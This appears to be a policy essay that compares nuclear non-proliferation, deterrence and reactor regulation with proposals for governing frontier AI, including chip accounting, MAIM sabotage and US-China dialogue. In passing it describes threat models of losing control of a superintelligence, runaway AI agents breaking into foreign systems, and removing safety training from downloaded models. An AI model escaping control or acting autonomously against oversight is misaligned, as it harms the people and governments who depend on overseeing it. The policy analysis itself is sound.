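Until the 1990s, inspectors verified the plants that governments had declared and had very limited means of looking for others. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and accepted inspections. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting regularly. To enrich some of the uranium, Iraqi engineers used electromagnetic separation, a method from the Manhattan Project. Few people were watching for the equipment because other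 countries had abandoned the method as wasteful.

Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. Countries that adopt it must also report on things like centrifuge workshops and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any location, often at a day's notice, and can wipe surfaces with a cloth so that a laboratory can check for particles of uranium or plutonium. By 2023 over half of the treaty's non-nuclear members had adopted the protocol. The IAEA still does not certify that the others have no secret plants.

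Inspectors seldom find a hidden plant on their own. They depend on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites, and Baker thinks nothing could replace those tips. The IAEA adds credibility, since other governments have little reason to trust what one country's spies report about its enemy. Declarations help too, even false ones, because a detailed lie is easier to check. For example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of barite, a mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret reactor.

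Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, a comment for the London institute Chatham House, call the safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq as the exception. Baker, by contrast, says the old system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants, but he finds no known major failure where the Additional Protocol applies. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a government with something to hide can decline to adopt the protocol, and a perfectly hidden plant would not become a known failure. Afina and Lewis also listed Iran, "thus far", among the countries where the IAEA had helped to prevent proliferation. Three years later, *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, by the former American diplomat Ivo Daalder, described a war then under way to stop Iran from building a bomb.

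### How much credit the treaty deserves

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, is a bargain between unequal parties. Five countries that already had nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being. Every other country that joined promised never to acquire any and to let the IAEA verify that it had not. In return, these countries got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Countries without nuclear weapons have complained ever since that the five have not done enough to keep that promise.

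In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade, but only nine have them today. An article in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026 argues against crediting the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the difference (Minval carries a Russian translation, and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* gives a summary in Romanian). It finds other causes for most countries' decisions to give up the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan stopped after the United States offered protection and access to its market and threatened to withdraw military support. Libya gave in to long American and British pressure. Sweden and Switzerland thought a bomb cost too much, while Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid was ending. India, Israel, Pakistan and North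 Korea acquired the bomb because they wanted it badly enough to withstand the pressure.

In one example, the article wrongly credits Israeli air strikes with destroying Iraq's nuclear programme. Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the programme that inspectors uncovered ten years later had developed largely after the raid.

The rest of the list is persuasive about what moved governments, but it leaves a larger role for the treaty than the article suggests. When the United States pressured South Korea in the 1970s, it wanted South Korea to ratify the NPT, among other things, and South Korea did so in 1975. Treaty membership and inspections gave governments under pressure a recognised way to show that they had stopped pursuing nuclear weapons, and gave their neighbours a reason to believe them. So the pressure and the treaty probably worked together, and nobody can say how well either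 would have worked alone.

Washington could pressure South Korea because South Korea relied on it for defence. No country has similar leverage over the United States or China, which together control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of AI computing power, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). A non-proliferation treaty for AI might therefore keep other countries out of the race, but it would do little to restrain the two leaders. For them, the better precedent is the series of treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles.

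Countries may also want more in return for giving up frontier AI than for giving up nuclear weapons. Sweden could do without a bomb without becoming poorer, but a country that gives up frontier AI, or the chips to make it, may lose a good deal of future income.

### Proposals for a similar bargain over AI

OpenAI's 2023 proposal would copy nuclear inspection, and several scholars would also copy the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, member countries would, as Hatz describes it, regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together deny essential inputs such as advanced chips to non-members. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+" that would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI under rules about its use and give the rest a share of the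 benefits. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests that only countries with good enough domestic regulation should be able to own powerful chips.

Any country could in principle pass Belfield's entry test by improving its AI laws. That is an advantage over the NPT, which counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a bomb before 1967. But somebody would have to judge which countries pass, and the United States might fail if Daalder is right to describe AI as "almost entirely unregulated".

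Sharing the benefits looks easier for AI than it was for nuclear technology. Under Atoms for Peace and similar programmes, countries received reactors and training, and some of this help was misused. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI company can let a foreign hospital or university use its model over the internet without handing over the weights, and can watch for misuse. It can also cut them off overnight, as happened to foreign customers of Anthropic in June 2026. A government that had given up its own chips in exchange for access would want a guarantee that it would not lose that access.

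LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in a podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, that governing the technology at home is harder and more urgent than negotiating treaties, for nuclear weapons as well as AI. Nuclear safeguards support this view. The IAEA checks accounts that national governments require plant operators to keep, and it would have little to check without them. The arrangement can also cover private companies, which run nuclear power stations in several countries. Inspectors visit these stations because the government has accepted the obligation and passed it on to the companies. This would be harder with AI wherever companies move faster than governments can write the rules.

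### Are chips like uranium?

Most of these schemes depend on controlling advanced chips the way nuclear agreements control uranium. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 study of computing power includes an appendix on this comparison, argue that chips are the best input to control because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical objects and come from a concentrated supply chain. That supply chain is more concentrated than uranium's. Many countries can mine uranium, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it relies on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces.

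Once chips have left the factory, their use is harder to detect than nuclear work. Afina and Lewis point out that nuclear materials leave measurable traces, so inspectors can sometimes expose secret work from tiny particles. Training a model leaves no such traces in a building once the racks are removed. About 300 stations around the world monitor for the tremors, sounds and airborne traces of nuclear explosions, but no similar network could detect a training run. A big data centre is hard to hide from satellites and electricity suppliers, but the same chips spread over many smaller buildings would be much less conspicuous.

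In one respect, missiles are a closer match for AI chips than uranium is, because they are manufactured objects that can be counted individually. Under several treaties, American and Soviet inspectors counted missiles, measured them and checked their serial numbers. At three missile factories, each side could station 30 monitors at the gates to inspect anything large enough to contain a banned missile. Inspectors could do something similar with chips, although chips are much easier to smuggle. New START later dropped the gate monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

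Here is how a chip account might look for one country over a year. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Declared on 1 January | 1,000,000 |
| Imported | + 300,000 |
| Exported | − 20,000 |
| Scrapped, with proof | − 30,000 |
| Expected on 31 December | 1,250,000 |
| Found by inspectors | 1,238,000 |
| Missing | 12,000 |

The missing chips are just under 1% of the stock. Whether they matter depends on what the treaty forbids, so the treaty would need its own version of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear inspection. Suppose it bans secret training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. One chip would perform 8.64 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so a banned run of that length would take about 11,600 chips, and the country has lost track of at least that many.

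Suppose instead that the government hides the loss by filling the racks with 12,000 dummies, so that the total comes out right. Inspectors would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy if they checked 311 of the 1.25 million chips at random, since each chip has a 0.96% chance of being a dummy and 1 − (1 − 0.0096)³¹¹ ≈ 0.95. That matches the IAEA's target for plutonium, provided that inspectors can recognise a dummy and can choose from every declared rack. Counting chips also avoids the 1% measurement error that affects plutonium in a processing plant.

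So the counting is feasible, but the significant quantity is much less fixed for chips than for nuclear material. A thief with half the plutonium needed for a bomb cannot build one however long he waits, whereas half the chips can do the same training run in twice the time. In the example, 5,800 chips would need 200 days. The number of chips needed also falls as methods improve. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the operations, 5,800 chips will be able to do it in 100 days. Baker therefore says that a treaty's threshold should change with the efficiency of algorithms.

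Checking the ledger also won't reveal chips that were never entered in it, which was the problem in Iraq. American prosecutors have brought several cases since 2025 against people accused of smuggling Nvidia's chips to China. A smuggled chip isn't in anyone's opening stock, so its absence from a declared data centre looks normal, and random sampling there won't find it. Inspectors would need the equivalent of an Additional Protocol, with tips from spies and a right to visit undeclared buildings. Factory records would be a better starting point, because so few factories make advanced chips that it should be possible to list almost every chip when it is made and ask where it went.

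Inspections would also require a definition of an advanced chip. Klyman and Piliero complain that Nvidia repeatedly got around American export controls. A company can redesign a chip to fall just below a limit, but nobody can redesign uranium-235. Iraq turned to an obsolete method of enrichment, and a determined country might similarly try using large numbers of older or ordinary commercial chips. Baker's estimate of what inspections would cost assumes that such chips offer no loophole.

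Misuse of chips may also be harder to detect than misuse of stored uranium. Someone has to remove sealed uranium to misuse it, but a chip can be used for forbidden work without leaving its rack, and from the outside a banned training run may look much the same as a permitted one. Inspectors could count chips to learn how much computing a country could do, but they would also have to find out what the chips had been used for.

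Baker's answer relies on work by Yonadav Shavit, who proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing. The company would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors could later check whether the snapshots match the records. These checks could expose the weights and the training method, which are what a company most wants to keep secret. Baker thinks states could accept the risk if engineers developed inspection methods that protected the data, since almost every country has disclosed where its nuclear plants are, and the superpowers told each other the locations of their missile bases. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections in the missile talks of the early 1970s for fear of spying, but accepted them in 1987.

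He expects the direct cost of inspections to be similar to or lower than what states accept for nuclear material. That seems plausible, since the IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was only about $150 million. He also observes that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began by inspecting little more than research reactors, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before the long-range ones that mattered most. He therefore recommends setting up a limited inspection system for chips early, with room to expand it when governments want more.

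Baker concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than the ones nuclear negotiators managed. This is convincing about access and money, where he can point to measures that states accepted, but less convincing about checking what the chips compute, where he relies on methods that engineers still had to develop when he wrote. He also concedes that states care less about AI security than they did about nuclear war, and so will probably tolerate less intrusion.

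Until such methods exist, negotiators could limit an agreement to what they can check, as the nuclear powers did in 1963. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to tell underground tests from earthquakes, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground. An AI agreement could likewise start by covering only the largest data centres.

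### Copied weights

Nuclear accounting works because stolen plutonium is missing from the store. If a thief takes 8 kilograms, the records should eventually show the loss. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory can't reveal the theft.

Running a copy doesn't take much hardware either. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hold it, and a few more would run it comfortably, compared with the 11,600 chips used for training in the example above. Inspectors tracking chips by the thousand under a treaty would not notice so few.

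Chip controls would still limit what a thief could do with a stolen AI model, because running a million copies of an AI agent takes a data centre. The controls would therefore offer some protection against a rival state automating its economy or army, but very little against one person seeking help with a nerve agent, for which a single copy might be enough.

Often nobody has to steal a model to misuse it. Klyman and Piliero say that many models just one generation behind the best are free to download, and that users can cheaply remove the safety training by training the model a little further on dangerous material. A developer who publishes a model can't get the copies back. Gibbons's critique in War on the Rocks, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. They are right, so chip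 accounting is mainly useful before a model is finished. After that, control depends on whoever guards the weights and decides whether to publish them.

Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should concentrate on restraining behaviour where they can't contain the technology. They cite the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which governed how warships behaved near each other without restricting the ships themselves. That agreement's rule about warning the other side of dangerous manoeuvres could become a rule about announcing large training runs. These are sensible ideas, but promises between states don't bind individuals who have downloaded a model. A government that wanted to check whether a rival was announcing all its training runs would also soon need information about the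 rival's chips.

### Who drew the line between peaceful and military use

Klyman and Piliero's main objection to the nuclear comparison is that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use" and AI has none. A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from spent fuel, steps they say have no peaceful purpose. The United States has nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, which aim to let partners have reactors and fuel without taking those steps. By contrast, an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs may also help someone make a neurotoxin.

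One reply is that people negotiated the lines between peaceful and military nuclear activity, and physics alone did not fix them. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium can be used in weapons, but France has separated plutonium commercially for decades to make new reactor fuel, and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium. Even nuclear explosions once counted as potentially peaceful. The NPT promised its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which enthusiasts hoped to use for digging canals and harbours, and the United States and the Soviet Union had a separate treaty to cap their size. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited uranium enrichment to 3.67%, which is not a physical threshold. Diplomats chose the figure because it was enough for power-station fuel and kept Iran comfortably far from a bomb.

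If that is how nuclear lines came about, negotiators could draw some for AI. Baker's example is a rule that developers must stop training a model once it reaches a certain score on a test of offensive hacking. Hatz cites Hickey, who argues from the missile treaties that designers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. In one of those treaties, the superpowers agreed that different types of missile must have distinguishing features, which the engineering alone might not have provided, so that they would not be confused during inspections or in satellite images.

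The reply is a good one, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Diplomats could argue over the percentage because enrichment is a physical scale that tracks danger. Uranium can't explode at 3.67% but can at 90%, and getting from one to the other takes time and centrifuges, which inspectors can look for. AI has no scale that tracks danger so reliably. The amount of computing used in training is the best candidate, but a model below the limit next year may be able to do what only a model above it can do now. Negotiators could still agree on a limit, but they would have to keep lowering it, each time asking countries to give up something that had been legal the year before.

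## Lessons drawn from nuclear deterrence

Inspections helped to stop more countries from getting the bomb, but the countries that already had it relied mainly on *deterrence*, discouraging an attack by threatening consequences that would outweigh any gain. In 2025 three prominent figures in American technology proposed a similar approach for AI, in which a country that tried to use AI to dominate the world would expect other countries to sabotage its project. Whether that could work depends on how far the conditions that made nuclear threats effective also apply to AI.

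### How mutual destruction could keep the peace

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, called this ability "assured destruction". He thought that being able to kill about a quarter of the Soviet Union's population and destroy half its industry was enough for deterrence. Donald Brennan, a critic of the policy, added the word "mutual", which made the acronym MAD.

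Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them. The remaining 50 can still destroy 50 cities, so the attacker loses by going first. Deterrence works only if some weapons survive, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union hid missiles in submarines. The victim also has to know who attacked, and radars and satellites could trace a missile back to its launch site. Both sides have to know which act will bring retaliation, and a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Retaliation also has to be close to certain, even if the leaders who would order it are dead.

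A good defence against missiles could upset this balance. A country able to shoot down the last 50 warheads its rival had left after a first strike might be tempted to launch one, and the rival, knowing this, might strike even earlier. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the superpowers therefore agreed to defend only two areas each, with 100 interceptors per area, leaving most of their cities exposed.

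### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the AI proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country that fully automated AI research could keep extending its lead, because its AI systems could design better ones, which could design better ones still. They call this an "intelligence recursion". The country might develop superintelligence and use it to invent new weapons, perhaps including a defence that cancelled every other country's nuclear deterrent. Or it might lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger everyone.

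A rival government would fear both outcomes and could not rely on a promise of good behaviour. It could also interfere, for example by hacking a training run to spoil it or by launching missiles at data centres, which are too big and too hot to bury easily. A leading country that expected this would have less reason to race and more reason to negotiate.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects with or without MAIM, and it proposes ways to make this less dangerous. Governments would discuss which developments they would not tolerate, and would try mild sabotage before more severe measures. They would also let rivals see what they are doing, and would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that they seemed to be preparing for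 a breakout. MAIM is meant to hold for some years, until countries have an arrangement that is easier to verify.

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the recommendation that it should. He breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
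2. If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplied together, these probabilities give about 25%. They are one researcher's judgements, and the product is sensitive to them. If each were 85%, the product would be 61%. The breakdown is still useful because someone who rejects MAIM can say which claim they dispute.

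### Seeing the project, judging it and stopping it

Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a photograph of a data centre can't show what a new AI system can do. Spies could fill part of the gap, because security at most AI laboratories is "remarkably lax", according to Hendrycks and Khoja. But Delaney points out that foreseeing the effects of an unprecedented technology is harder than stealing information about it. Many influential people in China also seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government could therefore have good intelligence and still miss the danger, or it could panic over a project that posed none.

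Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND worry that under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a government might attack a rival's AI project prematurely because of poor information. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence more dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that has prepared sabotage and publicly called it legitimate will find it easier to act on a false report.

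It is also harder to set a clear trigger for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a nuclear attack happens at a definite moment, whereas AI improves gradually. Delaney notes that the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step would seem to justify an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes a red line as a clearly communicated trigger for a response, and argues that the current MAIM proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

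Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. They add that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness, since American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The example is weaker than it looks because a blackout across a continent would be unmistakable even if the threshold for retaliation was vague, whereas the automation of research has no such obvious moment. Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg column from September 2026, writes that the industry has already entered a phase of "recursive self-improvement". Hendrycks and Khoja's red line is stricter because it requires *fully* autonomous research, and two governments could easily disagree about whether a company had crossed it.

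David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projected timelines run from months to years, and that greater openness would let governments agree on earlier red lines.

The threatened damage is also much less permanent than nuclear destruction. A company could rebuild its data centre, and copies of the weights might survive elsewhere. Rehman and colleagues add that a country that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try. Let *V* be the value of winning, *q* the chance of succeeding despite sabotage, and *c* the harm the country suffers if sabotage succeeds, beyond losing the project, such as wasted money or a war. If giving up is worth zero, racing is worth *qV* − (1 − *q*)*c*, so the threat works only if *c* is greater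 than *qV*/(1 − *q*). With a 10% chance of success, *c* has to exceed a ninth of *V*. Under MAIM's premises, *V* is world domination, so most of *c* would have to come from the risk of war, which already restrains nuclear powers.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even against a country determined to race. Such a country would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring the warnings. This is a reasonable case for delaying a rival, but deterrence is supposed to dissuade the rival from racing at all.

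In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford contrasts MAIM with MAD, which relies on a clear red line and devastating retaliation. He and Delaney also doubt that victims could reliably identify a saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test, because MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance rather than on retaliation, and fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who would carry it out. But they also want early sabotage to signal growing alarm, and a government can't take an attack as a warning from a particular rival if it doesn't know who was responsible.

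Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has been compared with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This is a better precedent than MAD, though not an encouraging one. Around 2009 and 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Iraq also continued its nuclear programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, whereas Syria seems never to have rebuilt the reactor it lost in 2007. Sabotage can delay a programme, but a determined government may use the delay to hide its next attempt.

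MAIM also depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, much as MAD depended on cities being exposed to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney lists measures for people who favour MAIM, including building data centres in remote places and deliberately not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. The second measure would have a serious drawback, because a laboratory that leaves itself open to Chinese government hackers may also be open to criminals who want to copy the weights.

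### Prisoner's dilemma or chicken

Kluth compares the AI race with two games from Cold War strategy. The tables below rank each country's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American rank first in each pair.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Chicken:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
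| US holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| US races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma and chicken differ only in which outcome is worst. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst outcome for a country is to hold back while its rival races and wins, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, the worst outcome is a crash, which here means that both countries race. A country that is sure its rival will race should therefore hold back, but each has a reason to convince the other that it will never hold back.

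The prisoner's dilemma fits the view of people who most fear losing the AI race. Kluth quotes President Trump: "Whoever wins AI wins." Chicken fits the view that a race between two reckless competitors could end in extinction, and Kluth finds it the better comparison because AI systems are already attacking other systems on their own. Which game fits depends largely on how likely one thinks such a catastrophe is.

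Kluth also notes that players can learn to cooperate if they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Suppose the numbers in the first table measure gains, and that one betrayal ends cooperation for good. A player who betrays the other gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses one in every later round (2 instead of 3). Cooperation can last if the chance of another round is always at least one half. The Cold War superpowers could expect many more rounds, but a country could not if it believed the first superintelligence would decide the contest permanently.

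MAIM is meant to change the payoffs. If sabotage reliably cut the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2 in the first table, each country would prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. That would resemble the stag hunt, the more hopeful game Kluth recommends, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. But carrying out the sabotage would start a game of chicken over whether the victim retaliates. Delaney's third claim is that the United States would back down. For people who would rather see it win the race, he suggests committing in advance to severe retaliation, like a driver in chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

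### Why some scholars reject the "arms race" label

Maas, who catalogued analogies for AI, and other scholars argue against calling AI competition as a whole an arms race. Their main objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. A missile is useful mainly in relation to the other side's missiles, but a system that helps doctors find tumours is worth having even if another country has a better one. Two countries competing to sell such systems can both become richer.

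The label can also make people assume the worst about a rival. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned against a supposed missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

The term "arms race" fits part of the competition over AI. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites the Pentagon's plan, announced in January 2026, for an "AI-first warfighting force". Models that write ordinary software can also find weaknesses in an enemy's computers, so the military race is hard to separate from the commercial one. But calling the whole competition an arms race encourages governments to treat every foreign advance as a threat, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would make doing so more dangerous.

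### How much was luck

Deterrence between the superpowers never failed completely, but McNamara later said of the Cuban missile crisis that "we lucked out". At the height of the crisis, on 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. According to Orlov, a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm the captain down. Other Soviet officers have disputed how close the captain came to firing the torpedo.

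On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, reported the alert as a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

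The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk had been a constant 1% a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 93%. Peace was quite possible in either case, even though one risk is ten times the other.

A mistaken report that a rival was about to achieve superintelligence could provoke an attack, as the false satellite warning Petrov received could have. Governments would probably have days or months to check the report, whereas Petrov had minutes. But he could wait for radar to independently confirm or contradict the warning, and no comparable instrument exists for judging what a secret AI system can do.

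### Arms control and the US-China dialogue

Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, wants to replace the race with détente, the easing of tension that produced the arms agreements of the 1970s. His June 2026 paper compares the United States' lead in AI to its monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949. He fears that China might respond to that lead by taking control of Taiwan and its chip factories. He therefore asks the two countries to negotiate AI arms control and a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. He also wants AI companies to sign a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

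Ferguson argues that the Soviet Union waited to discuss limits until it had caught up, whereas China needs an agreement now because it is behind and vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, when it rejected the Baruch Plan. Ferguson's case is stronger on what the leading country should do, since he wants the United States to restrain itself first. His non-proliferation regime would also have to start quickly, since he cites Anthropic's own estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months.

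The US and Chinese governments have begun with much smaller steps. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing uses "AI". In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

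The planned US-China AI incident channel has a close precedent in a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects the AI version to cover agents that break into foreign computer systems. Each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Without such a requirement, a president may learn of a runaway AI agent only if a company chooses to tell him, whereas a Soviet general would have heard about a missing warhead through the chain of command. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be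 close to the most that US-China relations allow.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. This goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump also rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, and that the details of the incident channel had not been settled. Disputes over American chip exports continued.

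A promise to keep people in charge of military decisions is hard to verify, because a strike can look exactly the same whether a person or a machine ordered it. The promise is still worth having if the person has enough time and independent information to reject the machine's assessment, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a missile warning to be a false alarm.

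## Two opposite lessons drawn from nuclear power

Nuclear power raises a more ordinary question than the bomb does, which is whether a government should let a company run a plant that could make a region uninhabitable if it fails. Some people want an agency for AI similar to the one that regulates American nuclear plants. Others note that the United States has finished only three reactors this century, and conclude that safety rules killed a clean technology and could do the same to AI.

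### How a reactor gets permission to run

An American company can't start building a reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves the design and the site. The applicant submits a safety analysis thousands of pages long, and the NRC's engineers question it, often for years. The burden of proof is on the applicant, so if it can't show what would happen when a particular pipe breaks, it doesn't get a licence.

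Reactor designers rely on *defence in depth*, a series of barriers arranged so that no single failure releases much radiation. In a typical plant the uranium sits in ceramic pellets, which trap most radioactive by-products. Metal tubes hold the pellets, a thick steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a concrete containment building surrounds the vessel. At Three Mile Island in 1979 about half the core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactivity inside. Chernobyl's reactor had no comparable building.

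Once a plant is running, the NRC normally keeps at least two *resident inspectors* there, federal employees who can go anywhere on the site unannounced. The NRC moves them after at most seven years so that they don't get too close to the people they inspect. They still miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid, leaving only about a centimetre of steel lining to hold back the coolant.

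### Putting a number on a meltdown

Regulators licensed the early reactors before anyone could calculate the chance of an accident. They required engineers to show that the safety systems could handle a list of severe accidents, such as the largest pipe breaking. *Probabilistic risk assessment* came later, with a 1975 study that Norman Rasmussen of MIT led for the government. In this method, analysts list the events that could start an accident and use a *fault tree*, a diagram of how component failures combine, to work out how likely the safety systems are to fail.

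In an example with invented numbers, a plant loses outside electricity 0.03 times a year. It then needs one of two diesel generators to keep cooling water moving, and each generator fails 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Crews restore power too late in 30% of these blackouts. A meltdown therefore happens this way 0.03 × 0.0004 × 0.3 = 0.0000036 times a year, or once in about 280,000 years.

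If one generator failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as a flood or contaminated fuel, the chance that both fail becomes (0.02 × 0.05) + 0.019² ≈ 0.00136. The meltdown frequency more than triples, to once in about 82,000 years. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators or their switchgear at once.

Analysts add up the probabilities of all the routes to core damage they can think of, and the NRC's benchmark is a total below one case in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Worldwide, power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five melted down in the three famous accidents alone, a rate of one in 4,000. That figure includes a Soviet design the NRC would never have licensed, but it is still a good reason not to take the calculated totals literally. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Rasmussen study's summary,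 after reviewers concluded that the study understated its uncertainties. Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes caused the Three Mile Island accident. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers. So these calculations can be worth doing even when the total is unreliable, because engineers can use them to find a plant's weaknesses.

### Making AI companies prove their case

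Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Affirmative safety* that AI developers should carry the same burden of proof. A regulator would choose categories of risk and set a maximum probability for each, and developers would have to show that their risks stay below those limits. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons made with AI and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

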